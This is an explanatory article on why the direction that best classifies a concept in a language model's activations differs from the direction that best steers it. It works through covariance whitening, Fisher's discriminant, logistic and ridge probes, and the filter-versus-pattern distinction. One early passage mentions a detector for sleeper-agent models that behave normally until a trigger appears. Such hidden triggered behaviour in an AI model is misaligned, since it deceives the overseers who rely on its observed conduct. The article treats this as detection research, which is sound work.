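# Covariance whitening and why the direction that best classifies a concept differs from the direction that changes it

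## Two things a concept direction can be asked to do

A concept direction is a direction in the space of a language model's internal states that researchers associate with a concept, such as truth, positive sentiment, refusal, or the gender of a noun. They usually find it by comparing the model's states on examples with and without the concept. They can then use the direction to judge from a state whether the concept is present, or push the state along it so that the model continues as though the concept were present.

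A single direction generally does not classify a concept and change it equally well, and much of the reason is statistical. Internal states vary for many reasons besides the concept. A good detector corrects for that variation, but a vector used to change the concept may not need to. The correction uses the inverse of a covariance matrix. It is based on covariance whitening, a change of coordinates after which every direction has variance one and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated.

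### Activations and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a list of numbers, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to that list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes the residual stream as a channel that all the model's components share. After a given layer, it holds the token's initial embedding plus the outputs of every attention and feed-forward block so far. An activation x is this list for one token at one layer. It has d numbers, so it is a point in d-dimensional space. For Google's small open model Gemma 2-2B, d is 2,304.

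The individual coordinates of x seldom mean much. Barez and colleagues explain that nothing in the residual stream singles out the axes, so one could rotate the whole coordinate system without changing the computation. Researchers therefore look for concepts along arbitrary directions, which generally mix all d coordinates. A direction is a vector whose length does not matter, so (1, 2) and (10, 20) are the same direction. Researchers usually measure how closely two directions agree by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles.

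The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. Its best-known illustration comes from older word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". In the modern version given by Barez and colleagues, adding a multiple of the direction to an activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly, and projecting an activation onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present. They use the same symbol for the direction in both claims, and the assumption at issue here is that one direction can do both.

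The hypothesis does not hold for everything. Some models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which no single direction captures. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) argue that asking whether the hypothesis is true makes sense only for a specific model, layer, concept and set of examples. On this view, a truth direction is specific to a model, a layer and a kind of sentence.

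### Means, spread and a picture in two dimensions

Suppose a researcher has a few hundred sentences with positive sentiment and a few hundred with negative sentiment. She runs each through the model and saves the activation at the last token. The simplest direction to compute from these data is the mean difference:

δ = μ₁ − μ₀

where μ₁ is the average activation of the examples with the concept and μ₀ the average of those without it. Other names for it are difference-in-means and mass-mean direction. The examples can be very plain. Barez and colleagues describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears. Its direction comes from prompts that ask the model whether it is doing something dangerous, half of them with the answer "yes" and half with "no". Subtracting one average from the other gives the detector.

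The mean difference depends on where the two groups are centred, not on how widely each one spreads. Covariance describes that spread. The variance of a coordinate is its average squared deviation from its mean. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations from their means, which is positive if they tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. A covariance matrix is a d-by-d table of these numbers, with the variances on the diagonal. To compute the within-class covariance, Σ, we measure each example's deviation from the mean of its own class and then pool the two classes. Σ therefore describes how activations differ among sentences with the same label, whether because of topic, length, style or anything else.

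Now let d be 2, and draw the activations as dots on paper. The positive sentences form a cloud with its centre at (1, 0), the negative ones a cloud with its centre at (−1, 0). So δ = (2, 0), an arrow pointing straight to the right. Each cloud has the shape of a cigar that leans to the right, rising from lower left to upper right. In numbers, let both coordinates have variance 1 within each class, and let their covariance be 0.8. (If one forgot the labels and treated all the dots as a single group, with equal numbers in each class, the horizontal variance would come out as 2, because the gap between the centres would count as spread. This is why the definition insists on distances from each class's own mean.)

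A vertical line halfway between the two cigar-shaped clouds misclassifies the top of the left-hand cloud and the bottom of the right-hand one. A line that leans the same way as the clouds makes far fewer mistakes. The direction perpendicular to this leaning line points right and downwards, along (1, −0.8), although the centres of the clouds differ only horizontally. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, draw much the same picture for the activations of a real model, with the best detector tilted away from the line between the class means. Under standard assumptions, the tilted direction is proportional to Σ⁻¹δ.

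### Reading and writing

The two jobs are different operations, and it helps to set them out separately.

Reading means computing a score from an activation. The standard tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher fits to saved activations while leaving the model itself alone. It consists of a weight vector w, also with d entries, and an offset b. The score is

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

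and a high score counts as a sign of the concept. In logistic regression, the most common way to fit a probe, the function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score s into a probability, and the fitting procedure looks for the w and b that make the known labels as probable as possible. One can also skip the fitting and use δ itself as the weight vector, as the sleeper-agent detector does.

A common measure of a probe's quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. For instance, 100 true and 100 false statements make 10,000 true-false pairs, and an AUROC of 0.9 means that the true statement scores higher in 9,000 of them. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing b or multiplying w by a positive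 number doesn't affect it.

Writing means adding a vector to the activation while the model runs:

x → x + αv

*From Weights to Activations* (2026) breaks steering into three steps: choose a concept, compute a vector for it, and add that vector at specific layers as the model generates text. The vector may come from a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", or from an average over many examples, which gives the mean difference. The number α sets how strongly the vector pushes towards the concept, or away from it if α is negative. Everything the model computes afterwards, in later layers and for later tokens, starts from the altered activation.

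A probe uses w to turn an activation into a number, and steering uses v to turn an activation into another activation. Both are stored as arrays of d numbers, so code will accept either in place of the other, but they are different kinds of object because they change differently when the units change. Switching from metres to centimetres turns a displacement of 2 metres into 200 centimetres and a price of 5 dollars per metre into 0.05 dollars per centimetre, which keeps the total cost at 10 dollars. A steering vector changes the way the displacement does, and a probe's weights change the way the price does.

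Yao, Li and Liu (2026) state the general rule in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. If an invertible matrix A changes the coordinates, so that x becomes Ax, a displacement v becomes Av. The weight vector w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw for the scores to stay the same. Displacements belong to the activation space, and weight vectors belong to its dual space, the space of linear functions on activations. Yao and colleagues prove that no non-trivial way of converting weight vectors into displacements gives consistent results under every invertible change of coordinates. The conversion requires choosing an inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles.

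Under a rotation, the two kinds of vector change in the same way, so someone who only rotates the axes and never stretches them can use the ordinary inner product to convert one kind into the other without contradiction. But this consistency is no reason to think that the ordinary inner product is the right one for a given model, or that a probe's weights, once converted, will change the model's behaviour in the intended way.

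A weight vector sorts activations into parallel lines of equal score (parallel planes, in higher dimensions), and any arrow that crosses those lines in the right direction raises the score. In the picture of the two cigars, where w = (1, −0.8), the arrow (2, 0) runs from the negative class centre to the positive one and raises the score by 2, as it should. The arrow (0, −1) points straight down and also raises the score, by 0.8, even though the average positive sentence is no lower on the page than the average negative one. A rise in a probe's score therefore doesn't show whether an activation has moved in the direction from one class centre to the other or just down the page.

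The distinction also matters in practice when researchers transfer directions between models. Sadeghi and Becker use one linear map from model A's activations to model B's and another from B's to A's. To transfer a steering vector from A to B, they apply the first map, but for a probe they apply the transpose of the second.

### What makes a direction causal

A high AUROC shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues separate a claim about formation, that the concept has become linearly decodable at some layer, from a claim about use, that later computation depends on the concept, and a probe provides evidence only about formation.

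Even a claim about formation can be weaker than it looks. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper about models that control robots, gives the example of a probe for a target object's position. If the target in the training data is always a red mug, the probe may simply track the red mug. Testing the probe on scenes where the relevant facts have changed guards against this, but doesn't show whether the model acts on the signal, which the paper treats as a separate property called steerability.

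Here, a direction is causal for a concept if shifting the activation along it changes the model's behaviour as a change in the concept would. "Causal" refers only to the effect of this intervention, not to why the model came to have the direction. Showing that a direction is causal requires running the model on the same input with and without the shift and comparing the outputs.

Changing the output "as a change in the concept would" requires more than having some effect on it. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, consider a model completing the words "He is my". An ideal shift from male to female would move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave the probability of "friend" unchanged. A shift that also made "friend" more likely would have changed something besides gender.

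A large enough push in almost any direction will disturb a model, so a test needs a baseline. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, compare each candidate direction with 100 random directions of the same length and with ten directions built from pairs of irrelevant tokens. They count a direction as causally relevant only if its effect clearly exceeds both. Sadeghi and Becker control for disturbance by measuring how much each push alters the model's predictions on neutral sentences, then comparing directions at strengths that alter those predictions equally.

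Besides adding a vector, one can remove the component of x along w, replacing x with x − (w·x / w·w)w, and check whether the behaviour gets worse. One can also copy that component from a run on one input into a run on another and check whether the behaviour transfers. Barez and colleagues caution that removal is hard to interpret when the behaviour doesn't change, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Removal can also damage neighbouring concepts, in which case a change in behaviour is weaker evidence that the behaviour depends on the intended concept.

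### Why the difference matters in practice

Many people train a probe and then steer with its weights. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this a probe-then-steer pipeline. Their method fits a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, scales the weight vector to length one, and adds a multiple of it to the activation. Park and colleagues describe adding the probe vector to the activation as the standard approach, but object that this is a "type mismatch" because the probe belongs to the dual space.

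The habit is easy to fall into because the probe's own score will always seem to confirm that the push has worked. Adding αw to x raises w·x by α times the squared length of w, whatever the model then does, so a higher score doesn't show that the push changed the model's behavior. To set the strength, Gao and colleagues borrow a rule that relies on this increase. The rule selects the smallest push that brings the probe's estimate up to a target probability. They acknowledge that an accurate probe need not supply a reliable steering direction, so they also ask that the direction stay stable when the training data change slightly.

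*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) collected reports in which the best vector for predicting behaviour differed from the best vector for steering it, and named this the "predict/control discrepancy". According to the paper, the discrepancy is not especially surprising, because a probe can exploit correlations in the data that play no part in what the model does next. Some later work uses different vectors for prediction and steering. For example, *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) studies whether a model has already decided to call an external tool before it starts to reason in words. It uses a logistic probe to detect the decision and a mean difference to steer it.

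## Why discriminant analysis and logistic regression divide by the covariance

In the picture of the two leaning clouds, the best detector pointed along (1, −0.8), although the class centres differed only horizontally. That detector points in the same direction as Σ⁻¹δ, where δ is the gap between the class means and Σ is the covariance within the classes. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ extends division by a variance to many coordinates that vary together, so the formula divides the gap between the means by the spread within the classes.

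Linear discriminant analysis computes this expression directly. Logistic regression never forms a covariance matrix, but under suitable conditions it gives the same direction, as does an ordinary least-squares fit to the labels. The three methods rest on different assumptions, so they can give different directions when the data don't fit the textbook case.

### Fisher's ratio

In *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems* (1936), the statistician Ronald Fisher wanted to tell iris species apart by the length and width of their sepals and petals. He looked for the weighted sum of these four measurements that best separates two species. *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI* (Mardia, 2023) recounts that Fisher measured separation by the difference between the two species' mean weighted sums, divided by the standard deviation of the weighted sums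 within a species.

The same criterion works for activations. The mean scores w·x of the two classes differ by w·δ, and within a class the scores have variance wᵀΣw. Squaring Fisher's ratio, so that its sign doesn't matter, gives

J(w) = (w·δ)² / (wᵀΣw)

The numerator is the between-class variance of the scores, up to a constant, and the denominator is the within-class variance. Doubling w multiplies both by four and leaves J unchanged. We can therefore fix the scale by requiring wᵀΣw = 1 and make w·δ as large as possible. At the maximum, the gradient of w·δ must be a multiple of the gradient of wᵀΣw. The first gradient is δ and the second is 2Σw, so

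Σw ∝ δ, and hence w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ

Substituting this w into the ratio gives its maximum, J = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. Its square root, D, is the Mahalanobis distance between the class means, which measures how far apart they are relative to the spread within the classes.

For the two leaning clouds, δ = (2, 0), and Σ has ones on the diagonal and 0.8 off it. Then Σ⁻¹δ is about (5.6, −4.4), which points along (1, −0.8). Fisher's ratio is 4 along the horizontal direction and 11.1 along this tilted one. If the clouds are Gaussian and equally large, a vertical line halfway between them misclassifies about 16% of the examples, while a line through the same midpoint perpendicular to the tilted direction misclassifies about 5%.

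The second coordinate gets a weight of −0.8 even though its two class means are equal. By itself it contains no information about the class, but it is correlated with the noise in the first coordinate, so the probe can use it to subtract some of that noise. A weight can even have the opposite sign to the corresponding gap, as sepal length does in the version of Fisher's method for all three iris species. Mardia gives a weight of 0.83 for sepal length and −2.20 for petal length, although both lengths increase from setosa to versicolor to virginica. Within a species, flowers with long petals tend to have long sepals, so sepal length helps to correct petal length for the overall size of the flower.

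This derivation doesn't require normally distributed data. According to Mardia, Fisher set up the problem without assuming a distribution. He assumed normality later, to calculate the error rate and to test a hypothesis about how the three species are genetically related.

### The odds when both classes are Gaussian

Suppose now that the activations in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance Σ. The density of a class at the point x is proportional to exp(−½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)). Let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of examples with and without the concept. By Bayes' rule, the logarithm of the odds that x has the concept is

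log(π₁/π₀) − ½(x − μ₁)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₁) + ½(x − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ₀)

When we multiply out the brackets, the term xᵀΣ⁻¹x appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. What remains is linear in x:

log-odds = (Σ⁻¹δ)·x + b, where b = log(π₁/π₀) − ½(μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁ − μ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₀)

The weight vector now equals Σ⁻¹δ in both direction and length. The result is also stronger than Fisher's, which concerned only weighted sums. Sadeghi and Becker note that no score of any kind achieves a higher AUROC under these assumptions, because this score ranks examples by their likelihood ratio.

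Logistic regression directly assumes that the log-odds have the form w·x + b and fits w and b to the known labels. With unlimited data, no function fits the labels better than the true log-odds. Here the true log-odds have the assumed form, so logistic regression finds them, and its weight vector is Σ⁻¹δ.

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove this for the probes they train on true and false statements. Their printed theorem also requires w to have length one, but that condition must be dropped because the best vector of a fixed length generally points in a different direction. Training a logistic probe on such data divides by the covariance even if the researcher never computes it.

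### Least squares, with and without the labels

A cruder method is to give every example with the concept the label y = 1 and every other example y = 0, and then fit w·x + b to these numbers by least squares. Let p be the share of examples with the concept, and write q for p(1 − p). The standard equations for a least-squares fit are

Tw = Cov(x, y) = qδ

where T is the total covariance, which one computes from deviations around the overall mean, ignoring the labels. It counts the gap between the class centres as spread, so it differs from the within-class covariance by one extra term:

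T = Σ + qδδᵀ

Here δδᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is δᵢδⱼ. It has rank one, meaning that its product with any vector lies along a single line, in this case the line through δ. Substituting it into the first equation gives

Σw + qδ(δ·w) = qδ, so Σw = q(1 − δ·w)δ

The right-hand side is again a multiple of δ, so w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ. Solving for the multiplier gives q/(1 + qD²), which is always positive, so w points in the same direction as Σ⁻¹δ.

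This argument is nearly as old as the discriminant. In *The statistical utilization of multiple measurements*, Fisher (1938) chose numerical labels that average zero and differ by one between the classes. He then split the total products into a within-class part and a part built from the mean differences, and found that the regression coefficients differ from the discriminant's only by a constant factor. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) apply the same result to neural networks in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*.

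In the two-cloud picture, ignoring the labels doubled the horizontal variance, but the inverse of the resulting total covariance still turns (2, 0) into a multiple of (1, −0.8). Using the total covariance instead of the within-class covariance Σ therefore changes the length of w but not its direction. The direction stays the same even if the data aren't Gaussian or the class covariances differ, provided that Σ is the average of the two class covariances weighted by class size.

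### Whitening, and two ways back

Whitening makes the formula easier to see. Replace every activation x by

z = Σ^(−1/2)x

where Σ^(−1/2) is the symmetric matrix that gives Σ⁻¹ when multiplied by itself. Within each class, the covariance of z is Σ^(−1/2)ΣΣ^(−1/2), the identity matrix. The clouds are now round. No direction is noisier than any other, and there is no correlated noise to subtract, so the best detector is simply the difference between the class means. In the new coordinates this difference is

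u = Σ^(−1/2)δ

To score an example we take u·z. Written out in the original coordinates, this is

u·z = (Σ^(−1/2)δ)·(Σ^(−1/2)x) = (Σ⁻¹δ)·x

Whitening multiplies both the class means and the example by Σ^(−1/2), so the dot product of the whitened mean difference with the whitened example contains Σ⁻¹. Marks and Tegmark describe their covariance-corrected probe as a projection onto the mean difference after whitening.

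In the whitened space, u is both the weight vector of the best detector and the displacement from one class centre to the other. These correspond to different vectors in the original space because weight vectors and displacements follow different rules when the coordinates change. Multiplying by Σ^(1/2) undoes the whitening and turns the displacement back into Σ^(1/2)u = δ, whereas the weight vector becomes Σ⁻¹δ.

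Whitening therefore doesn't determine which direction to steer with. Someone who whitens the data, takes the mean difference and maps it back as a step gets the ordinary mean difference, because the covariance cancels. The covariance remains only if they map the vector back as a probe, or add the probe's weights to the activation as though they were a step.

### When a small gap on a quiet axis dominates

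Any covariance matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, along which the data are uncorrelated. If we use these as axes, Σ becomes a list of variances σ₁², σ₂², and so on, and the formula splits into separate divisions:

wᵢ = δᵢ/σᵢ²

An axis along which the classes differ a little gets a large weight if the activations hardly vary along it within a class. Because the division is by the variance, an axis with a tenth of the standard deviation gets a hundred times the weight for the same gap between classes.

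Take two axes, with δ = (3, 0.3) and variances 9 and 0.01. The classes differ ten times as much along the first axis as along the second. The standard deviations are 3 and 0.1, however, so the gap is only one standard deviation on the first axis and three on the second. The formula gives

w = (3/9, 0.3/0.01) ≈ (0.33, 30)

The mean difference lies almost entirely along the first axis, and the probe direction almost entirely along the second. The angle between them is about 84 degrees.

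We can calculate how well each direction detects the concept if both classes are Gaussian. Take one random example from each class. The difference between their scores along a direction v has mean v·δ and variance 2vᵀΣv, so

AUROC = Φ(v·δ / √(2vᵀΣv))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than t. For v = w, the expression in brackets is 10/√20, or 2.24, and the AUROC is about 0.99. For v = δ it is 9.09/√162, or 0.71, and the AUROC is about 0.76. Using the second axis alone would already give 0.98.

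Adding δ to an activation has a very different effect from adding a multiple of w. The average scores of the two classes under w differ by w·δ = 10. We can raise an activation's score by that amount by adding either δ itself, (3, 0.3), or a multiple of w, about (0.004, 0.33). Both move the average negative example to the average positive score, but the multiple of w barely changes the first coordinate. If the rest of the model reads the concept from the first coordinate, adding the multiple of w will accomplish very little, even though the probe's score changes by the full amount. If the model reads it from the second coordinate, w is the more efficient direction, because almost none of the push goes into the first. We can't determine from the means and covariances which of these is true of a given model.

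Fel and colleagues put the same contrast in terms of two properties of a direction of length one: its predictivity, the squared correlation between the projected activation and the label, and its total variance. For classes of equal size,

(gap between the class means)² = 4 × predictivity × variance

In the example, the first axis has predictivity 0.20 and variance 11.25, and the second has predictivity 0.69 and variance 0.03. The discriminant has the highest predictivity of all directions, while the mean difference has the highest product of predictivity and variance. This product is a quarter of the squared gap between the class means along a direction, and among directions of length one, that gap is largest along δ. The mean difference is therefore optimal under a different criterion, which also favours directions along which the activations vary a lot.

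### How far apart the two directions can be

Could the two directions ever be perpendicular, or point in opposite ways? The cosine of the angle between them is

cos(w, δ) = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ / (|δ| |Σ⁻¹δ|)

On the eigenvector axes, the numerator is the sum of the terms δᵢ²/σᵢ², which is positive whenever the class means differ, so the angle between w and δ is less than 90 degrees. Adding a positive multiple of w therefore moves an activation at least slightly in the direction of δ.

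How slightly depends on the condition number κ, which is the largest eigenvalue of Σ divided by the smallest, or the variance along the noisiest axis divided by the variance along the quietest. The bound is

cos(w, δ) ≥ 2√κ/(κ + 1)

The proof is short. Write aᵢ for 1/σᵢ², and let m and M be the smallest and largest of these numbers, so that M/m = κ. Every aᵢ lies between m and M, so (aᵢ − m)(M − aᵢ) is never negative. Multiplying out gives

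aᵢ² + mM ≤ (m + M)aᵢ

Now multiply by δᵢ² and add up over all the axes. Since wᵢ = aᵢδᵢ, the result is

|w|² + mM|δ|² ≤ (m + M)(w·δ)

The left-hand side is a sum of two squares, so it is at least twice the product of their roots, 2√(mM)|w||δ|. Dividing both sides by (m + M)|w||δ| gives the bound.

If all directions are equally noisy, κ is 1 and the two vectors point in the same direction. For the leaning clouds, the variances along the long and short axes are 1.8 and 0.2, so κ is 9. The bound allows an angle of up to 53 degrees, and the actual angle is 39. In the example with the quiet axis, κ is 900 and the bound allows 86 degrees. For large κ, the lower bound on the cosine of the angle is roughly 2/√κ, which approaches zero as κ grows, so the bound allows the two vectors to be nearly perpendicular when the variances are very unequal.

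The angle can be large when κ is large, but it doesn't have to be. If δ lies along an eigenvector, dividing by the variance changes only its length. The angle is largest when δ has components only on the noisiest and quietest axes, in proportion to their standard deviations. In the example, this happens when the mean difference is (3, 0.1). The classes are then one standard deviation apart on both axes, so the two axes separate them equally well. But the mean difference lies almost entirely along the noisy axis, while the probe direction lies almost entirely along the quiet one.

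In real activations, the angle between the probe direction and the mean difference is large but not extreme. Sadeghi and Becker test a family of directions for steering, and at the probe end of that family, the cosine with the mean difference is between 0.25 and 0.46 (an angle of about 63 to 76 degrees).

### Classes with different covariances

The quadratic terms in the Gaussian derivation cancel only if the two classes have the same covariance. If their covariances Σ₁ and Σ₀ differ, the log-odds keep a quadratic term, ½xᵀ(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹)x, and the best boundary is curved. Fisher's direction still maximises Fisher's ratio, but a different linear score may make fewer mistakes.

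Logistic regression then generally settles on a somewhat different direction. For Gaussian classes, setting the derivative of its objective to zero and integrating by parts gives

w ∝ (a₁Σ₁ + a₀Σ₀)⁻¹δ

where a₁ is the share of examples with the concept, times the average of P(1 − P) over those examples, and P is the probability that the fitted probe assigns to the concept. The weight a₀ has the same form for the other class. Since P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, a class counts for more if the probe is unsure about many of its members. Discriminant analysis weights the two covariances by class size alone. The two methods still divide by an average covariance, but not by quite the same average.

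When the classes have the same mean and differ only in spread, δ is zero and the formula gives no direction. If one class forms a tight cloud in the middle of the other's wide cloud, a circle around the tight cloud would still separate them fairly well.

### Training data that a plane can separate

A more common complication is that the probe classifies its training examples without error. Such data are called linearly separable, meaning that some plane has all the positive examples on one side and all the negative ones on the other. This is normal in small probing experiments. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) explains that training data are separable with high probability when there are far more dimensions than examples. A few hundred sentences in a space of 2,304 dimensions are therefore very likely to be separable, even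 if the labels are arbitrary.

Logistic regression without a penalty then has no best solution. Once w separates the data, making it longer pushes every predicted probability closer to its label, so the fit goes on improving for ever. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens to the direction meanwhile. They consider gradient descent, the procedure that repeatedly adjusts w by a small step that reduces the loss. The length of w grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, and its direction tends to that of the maximum-margin classifier:

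minimise |w|² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example i

with labels yᵢ of +1 and −1. This is the plane whose distance to the nearest training example is as large as possible.

This happens because, under the logistic loss, an example with a high score on the correct side contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−score). As w gets longer, all the scores grow, and the examples with the lowest scores come to outweigh all the others combined. In the limit, only these nearest examples, called support vectors, determine the direction of w. Shifting any other example slightly would not change that direction, whereas every example affects δ and Σ.

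The maximum-margin direction is therefore not Σ⁻¹δ, though it can tilt away from the mean difference for a similar reason. Marks and Tegmark illustrate this with hypothetical data in which the truth direction is not perpendicular to the direction of another feature, which varies between statements independently of truth. A logistic probe tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference from this feature, while the difference between the class means still points along the truth direction.

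Training seldom reaches the limit. Soudry and colleagues show that, for almost all datasets, the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t after t steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. The loss shrinks much faster, like 1/t. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, describes late training as mostly growth in the length of w, with a slow rotation. A probe whose training stops when the loss looks small enough may therefore still be some distance from its final direction. The result is also specific to gradient descent, and adaptive methods such as Adam can lead to a different direction. Two probes with perfect training accuracy on the same data can therefore point in different directions just because they were trained for different numbers of steps or with different algorithms.

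### Ridge terms and the path back to the mean difference

In practice, most people add a penalty on the squared length of w, known as a ridge or L2 penalty. For least squares and discriminant analysis, the effect is to add a constant λ to every variance before dividing:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, or on the eigenvector axes wᵢ ∝ δᵢ/(σᵢ² + λ)

where I is the identity matrix. If λ is small compared with all the variances, this is nearly the discriminant. If it is large compared with all of them, every component of δ gets divided by nearly the same number, and w points along the mean difference. In between, the penalty mainly reduces the weight on axes whose variance is below λ. The angle to δ never increases as λ grows, and in the earlier example it falls as follows.

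| λ | w | Angle to δ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.33, 30) | 84° | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | (0.33, 2.7) | 77° | 0.89 |
| 1 | (0.30, 0.30) | 39° | 0.78 |
| 10 | (0.16, 0.03) | 5° | 0.76 |
| very large | along (3, 0.3) | 0° | 0.76 |

With the true covariance, as here, the ridge penalty only makes the probe worse. It is useful when researchers have to estimate Σ. Small samples tend to underestimate the variance along the lowest-variance axes, and dividing by a variance that is too small magnifies any chance difference between the class means there. The ridge penalty limits this magnification.

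Ridge-penalized logistic regression belongs to the same family when the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance and the data are plentiful. The calculation that gave the weights a₁ and a₀ then gives w ∝ (Σ + (λ/a)I)⁻¹δ, where a is the average of P(1 − P) over all examples. More confident predictions make a smaller, so a given penalty pulls the direction further towards the mean difference. On separable data, as the penalty shrinks towards zero, the direction approaches the maximum-margin direction, which gradient descent also approaches without any penalty.

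The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the activations. Sadeghi and Becker found an average within-class variance per dimension of about 0.01 in a LLaMA model and 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model. With λ = 1, the formula would give a result fairly close to the mean difference in the first model and would barely alter the covariance in the second. They therefore express λ as a multiple of the average variance.

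When there are fewer examples than dimensions, the estimated Σ has no inverse. As λ approaches zero, the formula's direction approaches that of the component of δ perpendicular to all within-class variation in the training examples. A maximum-margin probe can point in the same direction. If every training example lies exactly on the margin, all the examples of a class have the same score, so w must be perpendicular to the differences between them. The shortest w that still separates the classes then points along this component of δ.

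## Constructed examples where the right direction is known

The formulas show how the probe direction differs from the mean difference. On real activations, nobody knows in advance which direction represents the concept, so it is hard to say which of the two estimates it better. In constructed data, the experimenter chooses that direction and can compare it with what each method returns.

Neuroscientists ran into this problem before language model researchers did. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) discusses classifiers that use brain recordings to tell which of two tasks a person is doing. Such a classifier may give a large weight to an electrode whose activity is unrelated to the task and a small weight to one whose activity is related. Many studies nevertheless treated the weights as a map of where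 the brain activity related to the task was, and a surgeon who trusted such a map could cut in the wrong place.

### Filters and patterns

The simplest example has two electrodes. The first records the signal of interest, s, plus a heartbeat, d. The second records only the heartbeat:

x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d

Subtracting the second electrode's reading from the first's recovers s exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). These weights are equal in size, although only the first electrode picks up the signal. If s rises by one, the recording changes by (1, 0).

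Haufe and colleagues call (1, −1) a filter and (1, 0) a pattern. A filter w is part of a backward model, which estimates the signal from the data: ŝ = w·x. A pattern a is part of a forward model, which describes how the data arise from the signal: x = as + ε, where ε is everything else. A probe's weight vector is therefore a filter. The mean difference is a pattern because it is the change in the average activation when the label changes.

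A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress everything else. The pattern would be the best filter if amplifying the signal were the only task, but suppressing noise turns the filter towards a right angle with the strongest noise sources, so each weight reflects both tasks.

### A channel with no information and twice the weight

The paper's second example has two Gaussian classes with means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0) and this covariance within each class:

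Σ = [1.02, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15]

The semicolon separates the rows. The mean difference is δ = (3, 0), so the second channel, taken alone, contains no information about the class. The determinant of Σ is 0.063, and the discriminant is

Σ⁻¹δ = (3/0.063) × (0.15, 0.30) ≈ (7.1, 14.3)

which points along (1, 2). The uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one.

As with the leaning clouds, the second channel serves to cancel noise in the first. Within a class, when it is one unit above its mean, the first is on average two units below its own, because −0.30/0.15 = −2. The score x₁ + cx₂ has within-class variance

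1.02 − 0.60c + 0.15c²

which is smallest at c = 2, where it equals 0.42. The gap between the average scores is 3 for every c. With a threshold halfway between the classes, the first channel alone misclassifies about 7% of examples and the combined score about 1%. Haufe and colleagues report the correlation of each score with the label as 0.83 for the first channel, 0.04 for the second and 0.92 for the combination.

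### Getting the pattern back from the filter

Given a filter, we can compute the corresponding pattern. Take the score ŝ = w·x, with all variables centred on zero, and look for a forward model x = aŝ + ε in which the remainder ε is uncorrelated with the score. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ removes ε and leaves Cov(x, ŝ) = a Var(ŝ). Since ŝ = w·x, the left-hand side is Tw, where T is the total covariance of the data, and so

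a = Tw / (wᵀTw)

In the example with equally large classes, T is [3.27, −0.30; −0.30, 0.15], so w = (1, 2) gives Tw = (2.67, 0) and a = (1, 0), where a is the change in the recording for each unit of score. The average scores of the classes differ by 3, and 3a = (3, 0), which is δ.

For a discriminant or a least-squares probe this always happens, because w is proportional to T⁻¹δ and the covariance cancels. Someone who has the labels can therefore compute the mean difference directly and learns nothing more from the conversion. For other probes, such as those with a penalty or a logistic loss, the result is only close to δ. The conversion is more useful to someone who has a trained probe and plenty of activations but no longer has the labels.

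Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 artificial datasets, each with 1,000 measurements at 64 channels in an eight-by-eight grid. The signal made up 10% of the data, a second source that overlapped with it in one corner made up 60%, and random noise with a new covariance matrix for each dataset made up the rest. They trained logistic regressions to predict the class label. The resulting filters correlated with the true pattern at 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a penalty that favours zero weights and 0.76 with a ridge penalty. The converted patterns correlated with it at between 0.96 and 0.99, as did the plain covariance of each channel with the label. Every filter consistently put large weights in a corner of the grid that contained only the second source, so a significance test across datasets would not have exposed the mistake.

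Penalties brought the filters closer to the pattern in this simulation, but they don't make the weights interpretable in general. A filter may have few non-zero weights even when the signal it extracts appears in many channels, or need many when the signal appears in only one.

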